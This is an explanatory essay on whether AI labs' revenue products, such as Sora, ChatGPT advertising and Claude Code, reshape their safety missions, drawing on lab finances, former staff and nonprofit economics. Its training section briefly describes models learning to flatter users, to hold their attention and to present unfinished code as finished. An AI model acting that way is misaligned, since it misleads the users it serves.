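# Can revenue products fund an AI lab's safety mission without reshaping it?

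## AI labs' missions, products and sources of money

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems say their mission, the purpose they exist for apart from earning money, is to make advanced AI safe or to make it benefit everyone. This mission is expensive, and they fund it by selling products and raising money from investors who expect those products to sell. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers started in 2021, makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, the AI lab of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Critics think the need to sell products ends up determining what such a lab works on, while defenders think a lab can take the money and keep its purpose.

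On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora, an iPhone app with a feed of short AI-generated videos in which users could include themselves and their friends. Its launch post said people "can have a lot of fun with the models we're building". Meta had added a similar feed, Vibes, to its AI app the week before (Fortune, 2025). Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora* collected reactions from commentators, many of whom saw the app as a betrayal of OpenAI's mission. One contrasted chief executive Sam Altman's talk of needing trillions of dollars to cure cancer with the "AI slop videos" he was now launching. Altman replied that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that almost all of its research effort still went to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He added that the app would "hopefully make some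 money given all that compute need".

Altman claimed both that an entertainment app could help pay the bills and that it would not interfere with the research. Either claim could be true without the other. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The argument still applies to every other product the labs sell.

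### What the labs say they are for

The labs' stated missions are similar. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a study of how the big AI companies' legal structures relate to their conduct, quotes Google DeepMind's mission as to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI told the US tax authorities in 2016 that it aimed to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and its charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first.

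Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance profit against a public benefit stated in its founding legal documents. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic describes that benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term good of humanity. Willison (2026) compared the company's certificates of incorporation and found a slight change in wording, from humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement" in the 2021 version to its long-term benefit in later ones.

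These mission statements are too general to show how much a lab does for safety. A lab could adopt any of them whether it used half its computing power for safety testing or a hundredth. A lab acts on its mission through its safety priorities, meaning the staff, computing power, testing time and veto power it gives to preventing harm from its models. Those priorities can change a great deal while the wording of the mission statement stays the same.

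### Why the work costs so much

Labs spend most of their money on computing power, or compute. To train a frontier model, one at the edge of what AI can do, a lab runs many smaller experiments on specialised chips, then uses very large numbers of those chips for weeks or months. Once the model is on sale, each answer to a customer takes more chip time. Anthropic spent $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it on computing and infrastructure, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

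The labs also commit to buying computing power years in advance. By 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, $447.5 billion (including the first sum) before the end of 2030, and the rest by 2045. OpenAI has commitments of about $750 billion through the end of the decade, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of a Wall Street Journal report.

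Contracts of this size narrow a lab's choices. Anthropic's payments for the coming year slightly exceed what it would earn in four quarters at its latest quarterly rate, so it has to keep growing or keep finding investors. It still has some reason to sign them. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term deals, and it says such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

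AI labs are short of processing power as well as money. Axios noted in its report on Sora that all the frontier companies lack it for both research and commercial work. A revenue product, meaning one that a lab sells mainly to bring in money, can therefore help fund research but also uses chips that research needs. A video app may earn enough to rent more chips next year while using chips that a safety team wants this month.

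### Customers, investors and parent companies

A lab can get money from customers, investors or a parent company's other business. Each source puts different people in a position to make demands of the lab.

OpenAI has the widest range of customers. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions to consumers, model access and tools to businesses, cybersecurity products under a programme called Daybreak, and advertising. The company says its annualised business revenue doubled in the third quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Advertising is still small, at about 6 per cent of OpenAI's total revenue. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, put it at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales of 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes, 2026, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion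 Annualized Run Rate*), though holiday shopping may have temporarily raised the figure. Sora was an entertainment product, meaning a revenue product that people use for amusement or company, such as a video feed or a companion chatbot.

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Most of its revenue comes from charging customers for each token, or fragment of text, that its models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. Investment analysts at PitchBook (2026) estimated that businesses provided 80 per cent of revenue in the middle of the year. Rijo, citing the filing, reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the preceding twelve months, and that about 250 had brought in more than $10 million. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

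Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, earns most of its money from advertising in Google's search results and on YouTube, and can use that income to pay for AI research whether or not the research earns anything. Google also sells DeepMind's models to businesses and through the Gemini app, which was one of the two most downloaded iPhone apps in the United States when Sora appeared, helped by an image generator called Nano Banana. The failure of a single product would threaten DeepMind less than it would threaten a stand-alone lab, but DeepMind depends on Alphabet's managers for its budget. Despite Alphabet's wealth, Google announced plans in mid-2026 to raise $80 billion in outside money for its AI building programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

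Investors fund the spending that revenue does not cover. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Reports put the amount raised at either $81 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*) or more than $100 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to invest $26 billion between them, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Some of these investors are also suppliers, as Anthropic runs its models on hardware from Google, Nvidia and AMD, as well as Amazon.

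Investors fund a lab before it makes a profit, but they judge it by its sales, so their money doesn't remove the pressure to sell. In early December 2026, OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round that it had already scaled down, and Forlini names slowing revenue growth as a possible reason. A stand-alone lab therefore uses product income both as cash and as evidence to raise more from investors.

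### The latest figures

The most often quoted figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 3 December that cited anonymous sources. According to the report, this was about 20 per cent below OpenAI's internal target and roughly the same as two months earlier.

An annualised figure is a projection, usually made by extending the revenue of a short period, such as a month or even a day, over twelve months. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure; Landymore describes a method that combines income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of usage. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026 as a whole, which is lower than its annualised figure. Its revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and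 lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

OpenAI spends far more than this. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported that figure, citing people familiar with the company's finances. Cash burn is the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in. The projection was roughly 80 per cent higher than OpenAI had forecast, and the company expected to burn another $40 billion in 2027. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) was the first to report OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and puts the year's loss at about $38.5 billion. Spending minus revenue is only $21 billion, the figure in TechSpot's headline, so the rest of the loss must come from items outside ordinary spending.

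Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because the company had to publish them before it could sell shares. Its amended filing of 2 November 2026 shows revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of the year. An operating loss is the loss from running the business, before interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic's net loss for the same months was $104 billion, most of which came from a rise in the value of debt that can be converted into shares.

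The third quarter of 2026 allows a direct comparison, though OpenAI's side of it depends on press reports.

| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | about $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | about $1.35 | about 3 cents |
| Reserves | about $130 billion in cash | $146.6 billion, including a credit line |
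| Source | Dina; Forlini for reserves | Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* |

Two companies are too few to show that business customers support a lab better than consumers do, and OpenAI's loss also reflects how much it has chosen to spend. Anthropic's position is not secure either. It made an operating profit in only one of its last seven quarters, the second of 2026, and its quarterly growth then slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent.

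### Four terms and a comparison with newspapers

Cross-subsidy means using the surplus from one activity to pay for another that loses money, as when a museum uses its café's profits to fund free entry to the galleries. Neither stand-alone lab fully funds its research from sales, because neither has an overall surplus. Sales can still bring in more than the direct cost of serving customers. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic kept about 44 cents of each dollar of second-quarter revenue after that cost. That money helps pay for research, and investors cover the rest.

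A hybrid organisation pursues a social mission and supports itself by selling things. For example, a bakery might exist to train former prisoners and fund itself by selling bread. Its managers have to satisfy both the trainees and the customers, whose needs may conflict when the oven is busy.

Mission drift is a lasting shift of effort away from the stated mission, whether or not the mission statement changes. For example, a youth club might start hiring out its hall for weddings to pay the heating bill, and some years later young people can use the hall only on Tuesdays. In September 2026 Altman explained a delay in OpenAI's plans to sell shares by saying it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business" for the sake of its mission. In December Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff in a memo that revenue would be the most important business metric, and asked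 them to weigh a project's direct effect on revenue before starting it. *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It’s Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026) relays both statements, citing a Bloomberg report for the memo. The memo is good evidence of commercial pressure, but evidence of drift would have to show people, chips or testing time moving away from safety work and staying away.

An editorial firewall is a set of rules that keep owners, advertisers and sales staff from influencing what journalists publish. For example, a local paper's advertising manager cannot ask the newsroom to drop a story about a car dealer who buys ads. The equivalent in an AI lab would be a safety team whose findings the sales department could not overrule.

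The comparison, like the term, comes from newspapers. An owner may use the profits of a popular, mass-market title to cover the losses of a serious one, a newspaper of record or analysis. Critics say the serious title eventually suffers, because the owner and managers who learned their trade on the popular one bring its priorities with them. Harold Evans edited The Times of London for a year under Rupert Murdoch, who also owned the Sun. In his memoir *Good Times, Bad Times*, Evans made the related charge that Murdoch broke the promises of editorial independence he had given when he bought the paper. Murdoch's defenders reply that The Times might not have survived without the Sun's profits.

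Among critics of the AI labs, the commentators who attacked Sora come closest to this argument, because they objected to the product itself. Lévesque reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, arguing that the leading companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" because they need so much capital. By that reasoning, a lab that sold only sober business products would face market pressure too. The comparison with newspapers is also loose, because The Sun and The Times had separate newsrooms and readers, whereas a lab's product teams and safety researchers work on the same models and compete for the same chips. Commercial pressure can therefore affect a lab's safety research more directly.

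## The case that revenue products reshape the mission

Critics of the AI labs argue that an organisation that depends on sales puts more and more of its effort into selling, even when its staff still believe in the mission. Burton Weisbrod, an economist at Northwestern University, made this argument about charities in *The Pitfalls of Profits* (2004). Several former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have since made versions of it about those companies.

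### Weisbrod's argument about nonprofits

Weisbrod claims that an organisation's sources of money partly determine its behaviour. His main example is the YMCA, then the largest American nonprofit by earned income, which was opening gyms in wealthy areas. He argues that the YMCA would probably not be expanding there if donations and government grants paid for everything. The new gyms might bring in money in the long run, but meanwhile could divert money and attention from older ones in inner cities. The YMCA replied that its mission covers people of all incomes, and that its upscale branches often subsidise memberships for poorer families, a cross-subsidy like the one the AI labs describe.

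Weisbrod calls the danger that selling things will damage a mission "omnipresent", but he does not claim that it always does, and his cases are mixed. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse heating pads and humidifiers made by Sunbeam. More than 2,700 members quit, and the association later paid over $10 million to settle Sunbeam's lawsuit for breach of contract. In 1998 the University of California, Berkeley, agreed to do $25 million of research for the drug company Novartis, which got seats on a committee reviewing the plant biology department's research. Scholars from Michigan State University reviewed the deal for two years and found no evidence that it had tainted the research. But they found that it had damaged relations among the faculty, and they advised universities to avoid such deals.

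Studies of health care suggest that nonprofits and companies behave differently. Kidney patients generally got longer dialysis sessions at nonprofit centres, and fewer of them died, even after researchers adjusted for how ill they were. A 1984 study found that for-profit nursing homes gave more than four times as many sedatives as church-run homes, although their patients were about equally ill on arrival. Sedatives make patients cheaper to look after. But these studies compare organisations with different owners, so they don't show what happens to a single organisation as it begins to sell more.

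### What former lab staff say

Jan Leike helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems under control once they become smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded the team that month. When Miles Brundage, its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October, OpenAI disbanded his team too, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

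Those who left later blamed different things. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI around the turn of 2025, described the labs' race as a risky gamble with humanity's future (Fortune, 2025). Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, objected to a particular revenue product, the advertising in ChatGPT. She accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in money (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads*, 2026), but she doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises about how it used ads (The Decoder, *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*).

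David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn of 2026 and blamed the pace of releases. He wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

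Two people who left Anthropic in 2026 made complaints that support this argument less directly. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, wrote in his published resignation letter, *Why I Left Anthropic*, that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", but did not say where the pressures came from. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both companies, complained about the race to build superintelligence. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had no financial reason to flatter the company. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he called both labs' safety work inadequate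 to the pressure on it, but not fake.

Leike and Hitzig therefore give the clearest testimony against products themselves. People who resign in protest are also an unrepresentative sample of a lab's staff. Outside critics, including the commentators who attacked Sora, object to products more directly but know less about what a lab gave up to make them. Judging the argument requires looking at how a product could change a lab's priorities and what evidence that change would leave.

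### Dependence on whoever provides the money

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) sets out resource dependence theory, which holds that people gain power over an organisation when they control something it cannot do without. They have more power when the organisation needs the resource badly, when they can freely withhold it, and when few others can provide it. For example, a bakery that sells half its bread to one hotel has to listen to what the hotel wants, but it could ignore any one customer if it had five hundred regulars instead.

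The theory implies that large investors and chip suppliers have more influence over an AI lab than users of a video app do. No single ChatGPT subscriber can make demands of OpenAI, but subscribers matter when many react the same way, for example by cancelling because a more cautious model refuses too many requests. A popular consumer product could even make a lab less dependent on a few powerful backers. The theory therefore supports the general claim that money shapes a lab more strongly than it supports the narrower claim that entertainment products do.

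In its report on Sharma's resignation, The Decoder argued that the need to raise billions of dollars was forcing Anthropic into compromises, such as taking money from authoritarian regimes and working with the US Department of Defense. If dependence on funders explains these decisions, Anthropic's policies should move towards what its largest funders want, and move again when the funders change. A lab that turned down a major funder's demand, lost the money and kept its policy would be evidence against the theory. The decisions alone cannot show whether funding caused them, since Anthropic's leaders may have favoured defence work anyway.

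*More than a Metaphor* (Wry et al., 2013) discusses a similar criticism of the theory in general, that it has become little more than an "appealing metaphor". Almost any decision can look like a response to a funder, so the theory is useful only when it predicts which funders will get their way, and on which decisions.

### Rewarding the work that is easy to measure

A lab can measure its revenue more easily than the number of disasters it has prevented. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who rewards one task and cannot measure another. If more work on the measured task makes each extra hour on the unmeasured one harder for the employee, a bigger reward for the first draws effort away from the second. If work on one task makes the other easier, the same reward increases effort on both.

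A small example with invented numbers shows the condition at work. A product manager chooses how much effort to put into revenue, *r*, and into safety, *s*. Her company pays her an amount *a* for each unit of revenue effort. It pays nothing for safety, but she cares about it, and each unit is worth 6 to her. The strain of the work costs her ½*r*² + ½*s*² + *c·r·s*, where *c* is positive if the tasks get in each other's way and negative if they help each other. She does best for herself by choosing

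*s* = (6 − *c·a*) / (1 − *c*²) and *r* = (*a* − 6*c*) / (1 − *c*²).

When *c* is positive, her safety effort falls as *a* rises. The table shows what she does when the company raises *a* from 6 to 9.

| How the tasks interact | Revenue effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*c* = 0.5) | rises from 4 to 8 | falls from 4 to 2 |
| They are independent (*c* = 0) | rises from 6 to 9 | stays at 6 |
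| They help each other (*c* = −0.5) | rises from 12 to 16 | rises from 12 to 14 |

In the top row, the manager works harder than before and cares just as much about safety, yet she does half as much safety work. The company could correct this by paying for safety work too, but it would need a way to measure that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this kind of reasoning to explain why employers sometimes pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and staff respond strongly to bonuses.

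Whether safety work competes with earning revenue depends partly on the product. A bank that buys an AI model wants it to keep customer data private, so work on privacy also helps sales. Someone scrolling through a video feed gets no visible benefit from tests of whether the lab's models could help build a biological weapon. If the critics are right, a lab will first neglect the safety work that brings its customers no visible benefit.

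One could test this by comparing a lab before and after it ties pay or promotion more closely to revenue, as OpenAI's December memo might lead it to do. If the critics are right, staff should then spend less time on safety work that customers never see, but about as much on work that customers ask for. Weisbrod reports a partial parallel in nonprofit hospitals, where the heads' pay shifted from fixed salaries to bonuses as competition increased. Employers usually tie such bonuses to financial results. He expected the hospitals' social goals to suffer but said that nobody yet knew whether they had.

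### Who gets hired and promoted

Products can also change who runs an organisation. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik describe the replacement of executives as a route for outside influence. People who can secure a scarce resource gain standing inside the organisation, and with it more say over who gets the senior jobs. The new executives then make decisions that suit their own experience. Critics of newspaper owners make the same charge about managers who learned their trade on popular newspapers.

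Howard Tuckman, whom Weisbrod quotes, similarly expected that senior managers at nonprofits that sell things would tend to judge activities by what they contribute to revenue, and that boards would have to work harder to protect the mission.

OpenAI shows some of the signs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. Around half of its safety-focused staff had left by August 2024, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). By August 2026, when its head of ethics left, OpenAI had also closed its Mission Alignment team and reorganised its Safety Systems group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* warns against reading too much into this.

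Even heavy turnover among safety leaders shows a change in who makes decisions only if their replacements have less authority or different priorities. Researchers could check whether a lab fills its senior posts with people from sales and consumer products, and whether safety staff still report to someone who can delay a launch.

Anthropic is a harder case for this part of the argument. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that Anthropic's staff understand the risks and race anyway (Fortune (2026)). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Newton (2026), *The AI safety vibe shift*). If Anthropic's priorities have shifted, it is probably not because people who don't care about safety have replaced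 those who do.

### Competition for chips, staff and release dates

Safety researchers need the same chips that serve customers and train new models. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later found the team got only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. This is the most specific evidence in the critics' favour, because it compares the share OpenAI promised with the share it delivered.

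The safety team's missing chips may have gone to running ChatGPT or to training more capable models, which OpenAI would have wanted to do even without a consumer product. To blame products, critics would need to show that the team's share of chips fell when customer demand rose. If the share was just as low when demand was low, the company's research ambitions would be a better explanation.

A lab's accounts may not settle the question either. Weisbrod notes that nonprofits with a commercial sideline can charge so many shared costs to the sideline that it appears to make no profit. A lab can likewise count a training run as a cost of either the product or the research, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much one subsidizes the other.

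The effect of products on safety work is easier to see in release dates than in how a lab allocates chips. According to Meyer, OpenAI allowed nine days for safety tests of GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. Robinson's complaint suggests that the pressure to release quickly continued. If launches reduce the time for safety work, we would expect testing periods to get shorter before a rival's release, and launch dates to stay fixed even when testers ask for more time.

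There is also evidence against this charge. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, in the same week that Robinson's essay appeared, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. One shelved launch is enough to rule out the claim that OpenAI always puts its launch schedule first, but it cannot show how often testers get their way or whether they had enough time to find subtler problems.

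### Training on what users like

Customers' reactions can change an AI lab's models. Labs train chat models partly on human judgements. People compare two answers and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the lab adjusts the chat model until its answers score well. A lab with a popular product can add its customers' ratings to this process, or test which version of a model keeps people talking longer.

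People sometimes approve of answers that are bad for them, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter them, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A model trained to hold their attention can learn to make itself hard to leave. If the lab uses the same model elsewhere, those habits carry over into work unrelated to the original product. By contrast, The Sun's readers had no comparable way to change the articles in The Times.

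Hitzig argued that OpenAI risked repeating the central error of social media companies, which tuned their services to hold people's attention (10News). People have told ChatGPT about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that an advertising business built on those conversations would give OpenAI a reason to influence people in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She did not show that OpenAI had trained a model to influence people like this.

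This is the easiest of the critics' claims to test, at least for someone inside a lab. Researchers can train two copies of a model, one with customer ratings and one without, and measure how often each flatters users or gives in to users who are wrong. If the copies behave alike, the claim fails for that model. A lab can also keep data from an entertainment product out of the training of its main models, which would block this route even if the product were popular.

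Business products can cause the same trouble. A programmer in a hurry may approve code that looks finished but isn't, and a model trained on that approval would learn to produce more code like it. Labs that create such problems can also study them. Sharma says he was glad to have worked on the causes of sycophancy at Anthropic.

### Can a lab do without the revenue?

The obvious objection is that a lab with no revenue has no frontier models to make safe. Anthropic spends tens of billions of dollars a year, according to MarketWatch's report on the company's filing. That is far more than donations could plausibly cover. Without sales, or investors who expect sales, its researchers would have to study older models or depend on other companies for access to new ones. Weisbrod accepts a version of this point. He wanted governments to discourage nonprofits from commercial activity, but only if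 they also encouraged more donations, because nonprofits have to get their money from somewhere.

Critics can answer that needing money does not justify every way of making it, which is roughly Hitzig's position on advertising. Under this view, a lab can sell products, but it would have to explain why it chose each one and what limits it set. Critics can also point to the Superalignment team, which worked inside one of the richest AI companies and still did not get the chips the company had promised it. Revenue lets a lab fund safety work, but the lab still has to decide to spend it that way.

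A more radical answer is that trying to stay at the frontier itself changes a lab. Newton recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it paid too little attention to safety, and that by September 2026 their own company was worth $965 billion and preparing to go public. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of breaking their founding promise and argues that their positions have consistently moved towards OpenAI's. On this view, each dollar of revenue helps pay for a more capable model, rivals respond with their own, and everyone has less time to make the next one safe.

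This answer is strongest if a lab's presence speeds up the race. If rivals would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, its withdrawal would mainly have removed a relatively cautious competitor. Coxon's resignation doesn't settle whether they would have, because he saw the pressure inside two labs but not how the others would have behaved without them.

Robinson asks for less. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Many nuclear plants also sell electricity for profit, so his comparison allows a lab to earn money, provided that it follows its safety rules even when they delay a sale.

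## The case that revenue can fund the mission and leave it intact

Defenders of the labs accept that selling products creates pressure, but deny that it has to determine how an organisation uses its money. They argue that a lab can either keep its products apart from its mission and use them only to raise cash, or choose products that serve the mission themselves. *The Undivided Self*, a paper on nonprofits that run businesses, quotes a similar distinction from Dennis Young, who wrote that such organisations use commerce either to bring in income for the mission or to carry it out. A lab that wanted only cash could run a video app as long as it paid well, whereas a lab that wanted its products to serve its mission would need a reason beyond the income.

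### One activity that pays for another

Nonprofit schools, hospitals and museums have to break even on money that people pay or give voluntarily. In *How nonprofits grow*, the economist Estelle James (1982) argued that they therefore take on activities that give them "no satisfaction" to subsidise ones they value more.

Weisbrod, who warned nonprofits about the pitfalls of profits, also helped to write a simple version of this model. Sinitsyn and Weisbrod (2002), in *Nonprofit Organization Behavior in For-Profit Markets*, imagine an organisation that produces a mission good, *M*, and a revenue good, *R*. It wants to produce as much *M* as possible and cares about *R* only for the profit. It can afford any amount of *M* for which

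cost(*M*) − revenue(*M*) ≤ (1 − *T*) × profit(*R*),

where *T* is the tax rate on profit from the revenue good. Suppose a museum spends $10 million on exhibitions and sells $7 million of tickets, which leaves a gap of $3 million. If its shop makes a profit of $4 million and pays a quarter of that in tax, the shop exactly fills the gap. If the shop's profit doubles, the museum can put on exhibitions that lose twice as much.

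A curator who cared only about the exhibitions should therefore want the shop to make as much money as it can. Under this model, hard selling is not a sign of mission drift, and a lab devoted to safety could tell its consumer app staff to think only about revenue. Greg Brockman's memo, which asked OpenAI's staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, would fit the model if it applied only to products. If it also determines which research projects OpenAI starts, revenue is shaping the mission work itself, and the model no longer describes the company.

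The model assumes that the leaders want only *M* and that they spend the whole after-tax profit on it. The second assumption is more plausible for nonprofits, because the law bars them from paying profits to owners. Anthropic and Alphabet have shareholders, so some of their profit could go to them instead. Critics dispute the first assumption when they say that selling products changes who runs an organisation and what those people want.

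Sinitsyn and Weisbrod point out that an organisation that dislikes the revenue good would sell less of it than would earn the most profit. In *Interdependence of Commercial and Donative Revenues*, Segal and Weisbrod tested whether nonprofits sell things reluctantly. If they do, they should sell more when donations fall and less when donations recover. Among 2,679 nonprofits from 1985 to 1993, falls in donations were followed by significant increases in commercial activity in some sectors but not in others. Segal and Weisbrod attribute the difference to the organisations' varying goals and to how their costs and sources of income affect each other. James's account of nonprofits as reluctant sellers therefore fits some sectors better than others.

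### Why safety researchers might need frontier models

The labs argue that AI safety research, unlike a museum exhibition, can't shrink below a certain size when revenue falls, because researchers have to study the most capable models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI (training a model with a written set of principles), work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models.

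Anthropic says renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to retrain models and examine their inner workings. By this argument, a safety lab has to build frontier models itself, and donations cannot replace the sales or investment needed to fund that work.

The first step of this argument is true of only some safety work. Anthropic planned to study how deception arises by deliberately training it into models too weak to do harm, and ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. Researchers can do that kind of work on a much smaller budget. The case for frontier revenue therefore depends on how much of a lab's safety work needs its newest model.

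Anthropic also admitted that safety-minded research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and called this "a difficult trade-off". At first it acted like James's reluctant nonprofit. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research, but released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

By October 2026 Anthropic was less willing to hold back alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too. Critics would expect this change from a lab that had come to depend on sales. But a lab might also adopt this policy because it thought that a pause by one company would only let less careful ones take the lead.

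### Businesses that share costs with the mission

The second defence concerns why a nonprofit would be any good at business. In a competitive market, companies drive profits down until a newcomer would earn no more than it could from shares and bonds. Sinitsyn and Weisbrod reasoned that a nonprofit can do better only if its costs are lower than its competitors', and that this happens when a side business uses something the nonprofit has already paid for to serve its mission. A hospital can open a fitness centre using spare equipment and staff from its cardiac rehabilitation programme. A university can rent out its football stadium for concerts when the stadium would otherwise be empty.

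They checked this against 11,036 American tax returns from 1993 to 1997, all from nonprofits with taxable side businesses. Each of the 25 most common kinds of side business appeared significantly more often in some of the six sectors they studied than in others. Nearly 40 per cent of the health organisations ran medical laboratories as a side business, compared with about 1 per cent or fewer in each other sector. About 60 per cent of science institutes sold advertising, probably because they already published journals, but only 1 per cent of health organisations did.

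This is good evidence that nonprofits choose side businesses that are cheap for them to run, but weaker evidence that those businesses fit the mission. A rock concert, for example, can use a university's stadium without contributing to its teaching.

An AI lab can share some costs in the same way. Once it has paid to train a model, its researchers can study that model while customers use it. But unlike the empty stadium, a lab's chips are rarely idle. By this test, a good revenue product sells a model that the lab wanted anyway and uses few extra chips. A video app that needs its own model and a lot of processing power does badly.

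### Matching the customers to the mission

*Making Hybrids Work* (Santos, Pache and Birkholz, 2015) sorts hybrid organisations into four types, based on whether the paying customers are also the people the mission is meant to help and whether the benefit follows from the sale itself or takes extra work. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Customers are the people the mission serves | Customers pay and other people benefit |
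|---|---|---|
| The sale itself brings the benefit | *Market hybrid*: a company sells cheap reading glasses to people who had none | *Bridging hybrid*: a hotel laundry employs disabled workers |
| The benefit takes extra work | *Blending hybrid*: a college sells low-cost courses and also coaches its students into jobs | *Coupling hybrid*: a bakery employs former prisoners and also counsels them |

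The company that sells glasses has the easiest job, because each sale also helps someone it exists to help. The bakery has the hardest, because its customers will notice if the bread gets worse but may never notice if the counselling stops. *OpenForests* (Müller, 2021), a thesis about a company that maps forestry projects, applies the four types and summarises the advice for them. A market hybrid can safely take money from investors who want both a return and a social benefit. In a blending hybrid, investors who seek a financial return make mission drift more likely. A coupling hybrid should give its commercial and social work to separate specialists, measure the results of each, and supplement its sales income with grants that depend on social results.

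The general recommendation is to choose a business model that strongly aligns profit with social impact (Haigh, Walker and colleagues, 2015, *Hybrid Organizations*).

An AI lab that says it serves humanity has far more beneficiaries than customers, so it belongs in the right-hand column. Its place in that column depends on the kind of safety. Selling a product with better privacy also protects the people whose details a customer holds, but testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons takes work beyond the sale. A lab therefore resembles the bakery when it deals with the dangers that worry labs most. It should have separate safety staff, separate measures of their results and some money that depends on those results. OpenAI and Anthropic instead rely heavily on investors who want a return.

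Santos and colleagues wrote a guide for managers and did not measure how often each type of organisation drifts. A reader can use their four types to decide where to look for trouble in a lab, but not to establish that it has occurred.

### Selling reliability and selling attention

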